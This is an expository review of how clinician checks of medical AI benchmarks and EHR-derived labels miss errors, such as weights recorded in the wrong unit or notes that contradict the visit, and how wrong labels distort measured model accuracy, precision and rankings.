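*ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,500 multiple-choice questions about decisions in pregnancy care, based on the records of 976 pregnancies at one Chinese hospital. LLMs wrote the questions using rules from textbooks and guidelines. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) turns written consultations between primary care doctors and specialists into 100 tasks that require a model to search a patient's record, order tests or drugs, and write a plan. Cahoon and colleagues used an LLM to write the questions and answers for BRIE (Benchmark for Retrieving Information in EHRs),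 which tests whether models can find a patient's medical history in old notes.

| | ObGynLongBench | PhysicianBench | BRIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the check | Estimate the error rate | Repair the tasks | Filter questions and validate the generator |
| Reviewers | 3 residents | 11 physicians | 15 physicians, and 4 more for alternative answers |
| Cases | 100 random questions, all three residents on each | All 100 tasks | 675 questions, two physicians on each |
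| Material shown | Answer and the record up to the decision | Solution, checklist and record | Answer, supporting facts and whole chart |
| Result | 96 correct, 1 incorrect, 3 uncertain | Approval of every finished task | 508 questions kept |

The ObGynLongBench check has three strengths: the sample was random, none of the residents had helped to build the benchmark, and they saw nothing that staff had recorded after the decision. But they saw the proposed answer, so anchoring may have raised the approval rate. Xiang and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5% of all answers are clearly incorrect. One error in 100 answers is just compatible with that estimate, since it gives an upper limit of about 4.7% for the error rate. If the three uncertain answers are also wrong, the limit rises to about 9%.

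All three residents agreed on 90 of the questions, and Xiang and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.927. Their counts imply a kappa, in a version for three reviewers, of only about 0.22. Six of the 96 "correct" answers had one dissenting resident, and each of the other four answers was approved by only one resident. As in the example with two doctors, no answer was rejected by all the reviewers. The 96% may still be about right, but the AC1 is high mainly because the residents chose "correct" so often. The team could have used the same 300 reviews to check 300 different questions once each, which would have given a narrower margin of error but no information about disagreement.

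For PhysicianBench, a physician first compared each task with the patient's record, using a checklist that covered points such as medical soundness and safety. An LLM then edited the task in response to the physician's comments, and physicians approved or rejected every edit. They repeated these steps until no objections remained. Each review took about 20 minutes and tasks needed at least two rounds on average, for a total of more than 60 hours.

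This procedure works well for repairing tasks, but it cannot produce an error rate, because every task stays in the process until physicians approve it. The form also made approval easier than rejection, because reviewers had to explain only their objections. Liu and colleagues call the reviewers "second-tier" because a specialist had already answered each case and the reviewers mainly checked that the task still matched that answer. This division of work was sensible, since nine of the 11 reviewers worked in internal medicine and the tasks covered 21 specialties, but it leaves the benchmark dependent on the original specialist's judgment. The record was not a fully independent check on that judgment either, because the benchmark's makers had changed some laboratory values and diagnoses to protect patients' privacy.

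The BRIE physicians judged 92% of the answers consistent with the chart and 90% complete. A third physician settled disagreements about whether a question was clinically relevant. The team was more lenient with answers, keeping an answer if either of the two reviewers found nothing missing, invented or irrelevant. The reviewers disagreed about completeness for 116 answers, consistency for 41 and relevance for 32. Cahoon and colleagues examined 50 disputed answers and attributed most of the disagreements to preferences about the level of detail, which they thought unlikely to affect care.

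Clinicians' approval of an answer also doesn't show that it is the only acceptable one. Cahoon and colleagues had the LLM generate alternative readings of 100 BRIE questions, each with its own answer, and four more physicians reviewed them. The physicians accepted at least one alternative for 87 of the questions. Scoring each model's response against the accepted answer that fitted it best raised the average share of expected facts in the response by 0.12.

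After this one round of validation, Cahoon and colleagues ran the generator on admissions from 2026 and produced 1,000 new questions that no physician reviewed. One model found 73% of the expected facts on the reviewed BRIE questions and 70% on the new ones, which suggests the two sets are about equally difficult. The similar scores are weak evidence that the new answers are equally accurate, because the same model also scored 73% on the full set of 675 questions, including the 167 that the team had removed after the physicians' review. Its average score was therefore not sensitive to the faults the physicians had found. Having two physicians check 100 random questions from each new edition would be a more direct test of accuracy, and far less work than reviewing all 1,000.

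## Errors that clinicians' checks leave in place

A clinician who checks a label against a note can tell whether the two match, but not whether the note is right about the patient. Adding reviewers or enlarging the sample doesn't change this as long as everyone reads the same text. If a team reports that clinicians confirmed 97% of its labels against the notes, it has measured how accurately a program copies statements that may themselves be false.

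### A weight in the wrong unit

Suppose a man weighs 170 pounds, or 77 kg. A nurse reads 170 off the scale and types it into a field for kilograms, and the doctor's note then records his weight as 170 kg. A program extracts "170 kg", and a reviewer finds the same figure in the note and approves the label. The extraction and the review are both correct, but any score that depends on weight will be wrong. The Cockcroft-Gault formula, an older estimate of kidney function, multiplies by the patient's weight. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL, it gives 57 milliliters per minute at 77 kg, which suggests impaired kidneys, and 126 at 170 kg, which looks healthy.

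Confusion between pounds and kilograms is common enough to have its own category in safety reports. Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger (2016), in *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights*, examined 1,291 reports from Pennsylvania and found it in 300 of them. Staff can report only the mistakes that somebody notices, so the count doesn't show how often this one happens. In one case, a doctor entered 160 pounds as 160 kg for a patient who needed alteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. The pharmacy prepared the dose for that weight, and the nurses checked it against the same wrong weight. By the time somebody noticed, the patient had received about 81 mg instead of 65, and then bled into the chest.

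A range check would probably not help. *Deriving Weight From Big Data* (Evans, Burns and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 published methods for cleaning the weights in US veterans' records. The methods with a fixed upper limit had limits between 227 and 340 kg. One method instead removed patients with a body mass index above 70, but a man 178 cm tall and weighing 170 kg has an index of 54.

The most useful evidence that a recorded weight is wrong is another weight for the same patient. *A statistical quality assessment method for longitudinal observations*, which also used veterans' heights and weights, reports that comparing each value with the patient's own history detected errors better than fixed limits did. However, 5.29% of the veterans in Evans's 2016 sample had only one recorded weight in four years. A drug dose can also reveal a wrong weight, but only if someone calculated the dose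 from a correct one. The alteplase dose was calculated from the wrong weight, so it could not reveal the error.

When other checks fail, a clinician can still compare the record with the patient. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Safety Stories* (2018) describes a patient whose chart listed a preoperative weight of 13.2 kg. A physician's assistant remembered a weight of 6 kg from the last office visit, and after the procedure the patient weighed 6.2 kg. Someone who reviews a dataset has never met the patient, so they have no such memory to compare with the record.

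### The evidence needed to find an error

It is useful to sort errors by what a reviewer would need in order to notice them.

| Evidence needed | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| The note alone | The label says the patient had a stroke, but the note says the father did |
| The rest of the chart | The note gives a weight of 170 kg, but notes from earlier visits give 77 kg |
| A source outside the chart | The note describes an examination, but a recording shows that it never took place |
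| None that survives | The only weight on file is wrong, and nobody can weigh the patient again |

The same mistake can belong in different rows for different patients, depending on what else their charts contain. *A Harmonized Data Quality Assessment Terminology and Framework* (2016) makes a related distinction between "verification", which checks data against an organization's own data, and "validation", which checks data against an accepted outside standard. Most reviews of datasets by clinicians are verification in this sense, even when described as validation.

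Clinicians catch values that no patient could have. *A data quality assessment to inform hypertension surveillance*, a study of primary care records in Alberta, found women's weights ranging from 1.8 to 477 kg. A reviewer would reject 1.8 kg at once, but the note may not show the correct weight. Such obvious errors can be a small part of the problem, though. In *Quality of Hospital Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data*, a pilot study on heart failure, only 0.13% of visit records had an implausible combination of height and weight.

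Contradictions between visits were far more common in the same data. In 6.3% of visit records, staff recorded that the patient had no history of atrial fibrillation, although an earlier record contained that diagnosis. The figure was 12.1% for both high blood pressure and heart attacks. A reviewer needs the whole chart to notice such a contradiction and must then find out which entry is wrong.

### Notes compared with recordings

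Finding a false statement that nothing in the chart contradicts usually requires someone to have watched the visit. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine emergency doctors in specialist training through 180 visits and made audio recordings. The researchers then compared the body systems the doctors had asked about or examined with those recorded in the notes.

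The recordings confirmed only 38.5% of the documented questions about symptoms, and the observers confirmed only 53.2% of the documented examinations that they could have seen. Two researchers who independently read a sample of the notes still agreed on 98% of the entries about symptoms and 96% of those about examinations, a level of agreement that would make labels look excellent.

Part of the first gap comes from a stock phrase, "all other systems negative", which the researchers counted as a claim to have asked about all 14 systems. Excluding that phrase raises the confirmed share to 54.2%. The unconfirmed examinations also mostly mattered little to the visit. For patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers could not confirm 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose or throat, but only 3 of 55 examinations of the abdomen or genitals. A label about the main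 complaint is therefore more reliable than one such as "normal ears", which may well be true even though the note is poor evidence for it in these cases.

In *Lost in transcription*, Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 ward rounds in two Australian surgical units and compared what the team and the patient said with what the junior doctor wrote. Of 1,230 points that mattered to the patient's care, the notes recorded 67.6% correctly and 4.1% incorrectly, and left out 28.3%. One patient said she still felt nauseous, but her note reads "Denies nausea or vomiting". In another case, the team wanted to take out a urinary catheter, but the note said it should stay in. Both entries look ordinary, so a reviewer would have no reason to question a label based on them. Accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 88.9% across the junior doctors, so the errors in a dataset may cluster by author.

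Both studies are small and cover notes written mainly by early-career doctors, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020) used a different method, sending trained actors posing as patients to primary care practices in New Jersey, partly to check how faithfully the doctors documented the visits. Researchers know in advance what the actors are supposed to say, so they can spot false or missing statements in the notes without having to establish the facts afterward. Researchers can use such visits to judge how far to trust a practice's notes in general, but not to correct any real patient's note.

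### Gaps, judgment calls and records nobody reads

A reviewer who relies on a patient's records cannot detect information missing from them. *Validity of diagnoses, procedures, and laboratory data in Japanese administrative data* used chart review as its reference standard and acknowledges that this could not capture unrecorded information. If a patient has diabetes but no document mentions it, the program and the reviewer will both answer "no", and the program's answer will be counted as correct.

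Redaction can also keep reviewers from finding errors. When de-identification software has removed "Parkinson's" from a sentence, the reviewer sees the same underscores as the program. A "cannot tell" option shows how many labels reviewers couldn't check, although it doesn't recover the missing facts. The chart reviewers for *Coding of Childhood Psychiatric and Neurodevelopmental Disorders in Electronic Health Records* had two such options, one for notes that were blocked, as sensitive psychiatric notes sometimes are, and one for notes that contained too little information.

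Some questions have no single right answer. For example, a chart may contain several possible arrival times for the heart procedure registry. A reviewer's correction may then replace one defensible answer with another, or even a true answer with a false one. *Data accuracy in the Ontario birth Registry* had auditors extract data from charts a second time, but treated neither version as the gold standard. At some hospitals, nurses enter data in the registry while caring for the patient, so they may know things that never reach the chart. By contrast, *Data quality audit of the arthroplasty clinical outcomes registry NSW*, which covered an Australian joint replacement registry, assumed that the auditor was right whenever the auditor's data differed from the registry's. Under that rule, a correct weight in the registry would count as an error if the chart contained a wrong one.

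Finally, reviewers never see most records in a large dataset. Suppose an error affects one discharge summary in 1,000, or about 300 of the 300,720 in MIMIC-Note-Extract. The chance that a random sample of 171 contains none of them is 0.999¹⁷¹, or about 84%. Reviewers also cannot sample patients who should be in the dataset but are missing.

### How often people miscopy charts

Reviewers and abstractors also make mistakes, which matters because their answers often serve as the reference standard. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled studies published between 1978 and 2008. When people abstracted facts from medical records, the error rate ranged from 0.70% to 27.84% of fields, with a pooled average of 6.57%.

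Typing in data from a completed form was much more accurate than abstracting it from charts. The average error rate was 0.29% when one person typed the form and 0.14% when two people typed the same form and a third settled the differences. The hard part of abstraction is therefore probably finding and interpreting the fact in the chart. Typing the form twice won't correct an error made by somebody who misread the chart when filling it in.

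The wide range partly reflects how the studies counted errors. Some treated a date as wrong unless it matched exactly, while others allowed a few days' difference, and such choices can change a rate by a factor of two or more. The studies also compared the data with different sources, such as the medical record or a repeated interview, and Garza and colleagues stress that agreement between two sources is not the same as accuracy. The review's figures are also old, and error rates would probably be lower with electronic forms that flag odd entries. The review supports checking human abstraction, but a dataset builder should not assume that a particular team's error rate is 6.57%.

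*Validation of a nationwide clinical quality registry* (van de Sanden, Nielen and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer errors in a Dutch registry of operations for cancer of the esophagus and stomach. A physician compared 27 fields for each of 180 patients with the hospital record and found 75 discrepancies in 4,860 data points, or 1.54%. Hospitals must take part in the registry, its software has built-in checks, and independent registry employees usually enter the data, all of which may help explain the low rate.

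Error rates again varied widely between types of entry. None of the entries about deaths was wrong, but 9.4% of the ASA scores were. An ASA score is a doctor's judgment of how ill a patient is before anesthesia, so some of the mismatches may be differences of opinion. The entry on whether the surgeon had removed the whole tumor was wrong for 6.7% of patients, always because it was marked "missing" although the pathology report contained the answer.

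Van de Sanden and colleagues define validity as agreement between the registry and the hospital record. If a hospital had recorded a patient's weight in the wrong unit and the registry had copied it, the data point would have counted as correct. The check also depended on one physician, whose mistakes could have raised or lowered the rate. Two of the eight hospitals did not allow the manual review.

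When a person and a program extract different values from the same record, the person may be wrong. *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* (Hinchcliff, Just and colleagues, 2012) compared a rule-based program with a research assistant on 1,100 values from the lung function reports of 100 patients. They differed on six values, including one patient's sex, and the assistant was wrong each time, despite entering all the data twice. A team that treated the assistant's entries as the truth would have counted six errors against the program when it had made none. The reports came from a machine and always had the same layout, which suits fixed rules.

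### Revising a reference standard with the help of LLMs

Disagreement with a program can be a reason to recheck the human answer. Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues did this systematically in *Beyond human gold standards* (2025), using 1,020 abstracts of rheumatology clinical trials rather than patient records. Two reviewers independently decided whether each trial had tested a drug and how many patients it had randomized, and a third person settled their disagreements. Eight small LLMs then answered the same questions.

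Whenever at least four LLMs agreed on an answer that differed from the human one, a fourth reviewer rechecked the abstract. The reviewer changed the human answer in 38 of 88 such cases for the question about drugs, and in 18 of 45 for the number of patients. Measured against the revised answers, the original reference standard was 96.3% accurate on drugs and 98.3% accurate on the number of patients.

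The two reviewers had already disagreed on most of the disputed cases, but some mistakes remained because both reviewers had made them. This happened when the abstract gave the number of patients in each treatment group and the reviewers had to add them up. The original reference standard was 99.9% accurate when no calculation was needed and 97% accurate when one was. Statistics such as kappa and AC1 count these shared mistakes as agreement, so they can't be used to detect them.

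The revised answers may contain errors too. The fourth reviewer could read the LLMs' reasons, which may have anchored their judgment, and nobody rechecked the abstracts where too few LLMs objected to the human label. The LLMs were wrong, or at least failed to persuade the reviewer, in more than half of the disputes, so a team should not let them overwrite human labels automatically.

The method should work for some errors in labels from patient records, such as a stroke that reviewers attributed to the wrong relative. But a patient's note, unlike an abstract, may not contain the evidence needed to settle the question. If eight LLMs read a note that gives the man's weight as 170 kg, all eight will probably answer 170 kg, so no one will recheck the label.

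### How much more reviewers and other sources recover

Teams that use several reviewers and more than one source may catch much of what a single comparison misses. The evidence supports this for errors that are visible in the text. In the study of abstracts, single reviewers were right about 90% of the time on the first question and 94% on the second. Using two reviewers and an adjudicator removed roughly two-thirds of their errors, and the LLMs helped find more.

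Extra reviewers cannot detect errors in the notes if they have only the notes to check against. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 labels differ from their notes and another 40 match notes that are false. One reviewer who notices two-thirds of the mismatches reduces the number of wrong labels from 70 to 50. A panel that notices all of them reduces it to 40, and can then truthfully report that every label agrees with its note.

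Finding the errors that clinicians miss requires another source, such as the claims that hospitals submit for payment. Besides the manual check, van de Sanden and colleagues compared the Dutch registry with these claims, but only 10 of the 40 variables they had chosen were suitable for the comparison. Among these, 8.0% of the data points did not match. Hospital staff could settle 75 of the mismatches and confirmed a registry error in 31 of them (41%), while the rest were false alarms. Of the errors that the physician had found by hand, 44% were in variables that could not be checked against the claims.

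The second source also has to be independent of the first, so a weight copied from the last visit adds no evidence. *A framework for conducting GWAS using repeated measures data*, a genetic study of children's growth, used the program growthcleanr to flag values that stayed identical over time. The program also compares each measurement with the person's others to flag cases where pounds and kilograms were likely confused. The researchers removed every flagged value, which was between 4.2% and 16% of the measurements in each group of children. Some of those values were probably correct, so a team that wants to keep as much data as possible would have to review the flags by hand.

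Patients can correct some statements that no document contradicts, but only if someone can reach them. A hospital that builds its own dataset can ask a patient what he weighs, or weigh him again at his next visit. A team that receives his de-identified record years later doesn't know who he is, and if the record contains no other weight, the team can't tell that the recorded weight of 170 was in pounds.

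## How wrong labels change a model's measured performance

A wrong label takes a point from a model that gives the true answer and, as with the faulty kidney formula, gives one to a model that makes the same mistake. In general:

measured accuracy = true accuracy − share of cases where the model is right and the label is wrong + share of cases where both make the same mistake

The net effect depends mainly on whether the model tends to go wrong on the same cases as the labels.

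### Random errors in yes-or-no labels

The simplest case is a yes-or-no label, such as whether a patient has had a stroke, with errors that are independent of the model's. This means that the model is right equally often on cases with correct labels and on cases with wrong ones. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy and *e* the share of wrong labels. The model's answer matches the label when both are right, which has a probability of a(1 − e). It also matches when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Therefore:

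measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%, and a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 82%.

| True accuracy | Score with 5% wrong labels | Score with 10% wrong labels | Score with 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 86% | 77% |
| 90% | 86% | 82% | 74% |
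| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Random errors pull every score toward 50%, so the most accurate models lose the most. The gap between two models is multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong, so it falls from 5 points to 4 in the example. The better model stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong, but a narrower gap is harder to distinguish from chance. With 10% wrong labels, a team that tests both models on the same patients needs about 1.6 times as many patients to detect the difference as reliably as it would with correct labels.

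A perfect model scores 1 − e, where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. If a model scores well above that, either it repeats some of the labels' mistakes or the estimate of e is too high. *TamilEOT* (2026), which presents a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the phone has finished talking, estimates that its labels are 97.1% accurate and warns that a score much above this would mean agreeing with the labelers' errors. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from one listener who checked 197 clips and made three mistakes. The best model scored only 86%, so label errors didn't limit its score.

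### Answers with many possible values

Two wrong answers rarely coincide when the answer is a number or a date. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses a simple model of label noise for questions with k possible answers, in which a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong answers. A model that is also wrong then matches the label with a probability of 1 ÷ (k − 1):

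measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e ÷ (k − 1)

When there are two possible answers, this is the same as the yes-or-no formula. When there are many, the last term is close to zero, so measured accuracy is close to a(1 − e). If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores about 85.5%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores about 81%. The loss can be much larger. Ye and colleagues estimate that it is 16 to 23 points for leading models on MedCalc-Bench.

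In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) had an LLM fill in forms with 61 facts, such as dates and tumor stages, about each of 100 prostate cancer patients. They compared its answers with forms that hospital staff had completed. A medical physicist checked the staff's forms for ten of the patients and corrected about 7.5% of the values. If the staff's errors are independent of the LLM's, an LLM that gets 90% of the values right would score about 83% against the uncorrected forms.

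On the forms for 24 patients, staff had left out the date when a doctor assessed how well the patient coped with daily life, so any date from the LLM counted as a mismatch. The notes did contain the date for 23 of these patients, and the LLM had given it correctly for 14 of them.

### Models that repeat the labels' mistakes

These formulas fail if a model's mistakes are related to the label errors. Suppose that 20 of 100 labels for a numerical answer are wrong. Model A is right on 90% of cases, whether or not the label is correct. Model B is right on all 80 cases with correct labels but on only five of the other 20. On the remaining 15, it gives the same wrong answer as the label.

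| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 80 cases with correct labels | 72 | 80 |
| Right answers on the 20 cases with wrong labels | 18 | 5 |
| Answers that repeat the label's mistake | 0 | 15 |
| True accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Measured accuracy | 72% | 95% |

Model B is less accurate but scores 23 points higher. (With yes-or-no labels, model A would score 74%, because its two wrong answers on the mislabeled cases would match the labels.)

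A model can easily share a labeler's mistakes. It may read the same false note, or it may have learned from labels with the same faults. This can also happen when an LLM produced the labels, because LLMs tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 LLMs to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two LLMs were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Part of this agreement may be due to faults in the official answers, since two LLMs that both give the true answer to a mislabeled question would count as making the same mistake.

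Kim and colleagues found that more accurate LLMs had more mistakes in common, even when they came from different companies. They also used one LLM as the labeler, treating its answers as the answer key. This made less accurate LLMs look better than they were, especially those from the same company as the labeler, and made more accurate ones look worse. An LLM that is better than the labeler gets no credit for the cases it got right and the labeler got wrong.

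Shared errors can inflate sensitivity as well as accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes an invented example in which 20% of people have the disease and the reference test finds only half of those cases. Among 1,000 people, 200 are ill and the reference test finds 100. A new test finds 160 of the 200, a true sensitivity of 80%. If its errors are independent of the reference test's, it finds 80 of the 100 patients the reference test found, and its measured sensitivity is also 80%. But if both tests tend to miss the same people, the new test might find 96 of those 100 patients and only 64 of the 100 the reference test missed. Its measured sensitivity is then 96%, although it still misses 40 of the 200 people who are ill. Labels from patient records could have the same effect if staff mostly record severe cases and a model mostly recognizes those.

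### Changes in the ranking of models

Wrong labels usually distort comparisons between models less than they distort each model's score, because all the models are scored against the same labels. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of how well LLMs judge and control the running time of code, includes a simulation in which 15% of the labels were wrong at random. The difference between two models' scores would have varied 1.8 to 3 times as much if each model had been scored against its own set of wrong labels. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports a similar result for medical tests. In its simulations, an imperfect reference standard strongly distorted the difference in sensitivity or specificity between two tests only when one test but not the other shared the standard's errors.

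Real models differ in how often they reproduce label errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared 34 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Correcting the errors they found barely changed the ranking on the whole test. But on just the photographs with corrected labels, a large model called NASNet fell from first place to 29th when the corrected labels replaced the original ones, while a small model, ResNet-18, rose from last place to first.

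Northcutt and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at learning the labelers' systematic mistakes. Their method of finding errors may also have contributed to the change in rankings on the corrected photographs. They used ResNet-50, from the same family as ResNet-18, to propose the corrections that people then confirmed, and ResNet-50 rose from 20th place to second on those photographs. The overall ranking hardly moved because the corrected photographs made up only about 3% of the test. If the share had been about 9%, ResNet-18 would have been more accurate than ResNet-50 by the corrected labels.

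Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of the examples in one widely used set that tests how well AI agents turn questions into database queries. They corrected a random sample of 100 examples from the larger collection to which this set belongs and retested 16 agents. One agent rose from seventh place, with 62%, to first, with 81%, and some agents moved by as many as nine places. Wrong labels don't explain all of this movement, because agents with similar scores can easily swap places on 100 examples and the corrections changed some questions as well as answers.

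Benchmark builders can also concentrate wrong labels by accident when they keep only the cases that models find hard. Suppose 50 of 1,000 numerical labels are wrong, and a team keeps only the cases where a model with a true accuracy of 90% disagrees with the label. The team keeps 95 of the 950 correct labels but nearly all of the 50 wrong ones, so about a third of the labels in the new benchmark are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined a photograph benchmark built from cases that models had failed. Accepting corrected answers alongside the original ones raised the score of the best of 103 models from 62.5% to 70.5%. About half of that model's apparent errors were on photographs for which the original benchmark accepted no correct answer. Here too, the corrections changed the models' ranking less than their scores.

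In one medical study, rechecking disputed labels nearly closed the gap between two models. *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring* compared the models' scores with a consensus of human raters on 200 patients. GPT-OSS-120B, with scoring guidelines in its prompt, agreed with the consensus on 157 patients (78.5%), and GPT-5, without guidelines, on 149 (74.5%). A review of the disagreements favored GPT-OSS-120B in 11 cases and GPT-5 in 17, which raises their accuracy to 84% and 83%. The review could not settle another 10 cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 12 for GPT-5. If these count as correct, both models reach 89%. This kind of recheck can raise a model's score but not lower it, because it leaves out cases in which the model and the raters made the same mistake.

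### Rare conditions

When a condition is rare, most positive labels can be false, as in the earlier example based on New Zealand's stroke data, and this distorts models' scores. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 patients have had a stroke, and that the labels have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. The labels would mark 376 patients as having had a stroke, 196 of them wrongly. The table shows how a perfect model would score against these labels, and against labels with the same sensitivity and specificity for a more common condition.

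| | 2% have the condition | 20% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Correct positive labels | 180 | 1,800 |
| False positive labels | 196 | 160 |
| Missed patients | 20 | 200 |
| Perfect model's measured accuracy | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| Perfect model's measured precision | 90% | 90% |
| Perfect model's measured recall | 48% | 92% |
| Perfect model's measured F1 | 0.63 | 0.91 |

For the rare condition, the perfect model appears to miss more than half of the patients who have it. Its accuracy still looks excellent, but a model that answered "no" for everyone would score 96.2%. Recall, or sensitivity, is not supposed to depend on how common a condition is, but *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) used simulations to show that it does when the reference standard contains errors. A model may therefore seem to perform worse at a second hospital only because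 the condition is rarer there.

False negatives in the labels can do similar damage to measured precision. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, reviewers read the notes of 1,067 intensive care patients and found 48 (4.5%) who had recently lived in a nursing home or similar facility. An LLM flagged 86 patients, including 45 of the 48, for a precision of 52%. The researchers then reread the notes of the other 41 and concluded that the LLM had been right about 35 of them, which raised its precision to about 93% (80 of 86). Including two errors of the opposite kind, the researchers found 37 wrong labels. These were only 3.5% of the total, but they had nearly halved the measured precision.

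### Gestational diabetes in Dublin

Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records*, studied how errors in real records affect both testing and training. They used 37,651 pregnancy records from 2018 to 2022 at the Coombe Hospital in Dublin. Their models used data collected around the 12th week to predict whether a woman would develop gestational diabetes, a form of diabetes that begins during pregnancy. The recorded label came from a menu in the hospital's record system. The reference standard was a list kept by the hospital's diabetes team, who added each patient when a laboratory test confirmed the diagnosis.

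The two sources agreed on 3,388 pregnancies with the disease and 32,928 without it. The records missed 564 diagnoses on the team's list and contained 771 that were not on it. The sources disagreed on only 3.5% of the labels, but those 771 diagnoses made up 18.5% of the positive labels in the records.

Germaine and colleagues created a set of "validated" labels by keeping only the records on which both sources agreed. They also left out 2020, when the pandemic disrupted testing. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on each set of labels.

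| Training labels | Test labels | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated | Validated | 0.817 | 0.450 |
| Recorded | Validated | 0.817 | 0.451 |
| Validated | Recorded | 0.814 | 0.395 |

Average precision measures how well a model places patients with the disease at the top of a list ordered by predicted risk. To calculate it, one takes each patient with a positive label, finds the share of positive labels among all patients from the top of the list down to and including that patient, and averages these shares. A random order gives a value close to the prevalence, which was about 0.1 here.

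Training on the recorded labels made almost no difference. This was also true of three more complex kinds of model, whose AUROC changed by at most 0.004 and average precision by at most 0.006. Testing the same model on the recorded labels also hardly changed the AUROC, but it lowered average precision by 0.055, or about an eighth.

The drop doesn't show how much correcting the labels would have changed the score, because Germaine and colleagues removed the disputed records instead of correcting them. The validated and recorded labels are identical where the sources agree, so the lower average precision must come from the disputed records, which only the test with recorded labels included. Some of these records' labels were probably wrong, but the patients may also have been harder to predict whichever label was used. Testing the model on all the records, with the diabetes team's diagnoses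 as the labels, would have helped separate the two effects.

The steady AUROC is also informative, because random errors would have lowered it. A formula in *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) leads to this relationship:

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (share of positive labels that are right − share of negative labels that are wrong) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If the diabetes team's list is correct, these shares are 81.5% and 1.7%. Random errors would then have reduced an AUROC of 0.817 to about 0.75, but the model scored 0.814, so the errors were not random. The model must have rated most women with unconfirmed diagnoses as fairly high-risk. Some of them may really have had diabetes, since the team kept its list by hand and could have missed patients. Or midwives may have been quicker to record diabetes in women with known risk factors, in which case the model's score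 was higher because its predictions matched their mistakes. Average precision could still fall if few of these women were at the very top of the model's ranking, where errors affect it most.

The formula also implies that random errors don't change which model has the highest AUROC, as long as the labels are better than chance. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) found that developers can train a model for the best AUROC without knowing the error rates.

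Germaine and colleagues also tested the effect of random errors by switching up to 90% of the validated labels. Models became gradually worse as errors in their training labels increased. False positives did more harm than false negatives, partly because there are far more negative labels to switch. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, switching 10% of the negative labels creates 90 false positives, while switching 10% of the positive ones creates only 10 false negatives.

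When the researchers added false positives to the test labels instead, AUROC fell steadily, but average precision first fell and then rose. Once most patients have a positive label, almost any patient the model ranks near the top counts as correct. A high average precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of positive labels.

### A new reference standard for knee X-rays

The choice of labels can also affect whether AI seems to help the people who use it. The evidence here comes from image labels, not patient records. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 Hungarian high school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. Each student did this twice, 28 days apart, once with AI help and once without. About half started with the AI. The AI was trained on the labels of the public collection that supplied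 the X-rays, and the researchers chose the images so that it would be wrong on 15 of the 50 according to those labels.

AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the collection's labels, a gain that chance would not easily explain. A radiologist and two radiology residents also graded the images without seeing those labels and settled their disagreements in a meeting. They considered 23 images indeterminate. On the other 27, AI help raised the students' accuracy from 78.4% to 80.8% by the new labels, a gain that could be due to chance.

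Most of this change came from leaving out the indeterminate images, not from the new labels. The gain on the same 27 images was also small under the old labels, and could be due to chance. Seeing the AI's answer had raised accuracy, as measured by the old labels, by 7.7 points on the indeterminate images and by 2.5 points on the rest. The AI's answers had mainly moved students toward the collection's labels on images that the doctors could not classify.

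Baltay and colleagues also scored all 50 images with the new labels. The benefit almost vanished when they counted the indeterminate knees as healthy, and it remained small and uncertain when they counted them as arthritic.

The benefit hardly shrank when measured by balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), which rose by 4.9 points with the old labels and by 4.6 points with the new ones on the 27 images. However, only six of those images showed healthy knees, so the new specificity is very uncertain. The uneven mix also explains why the students scored so much higher with the new labels, since answering "arthritis" every time would have been right on 77.8% of the images.

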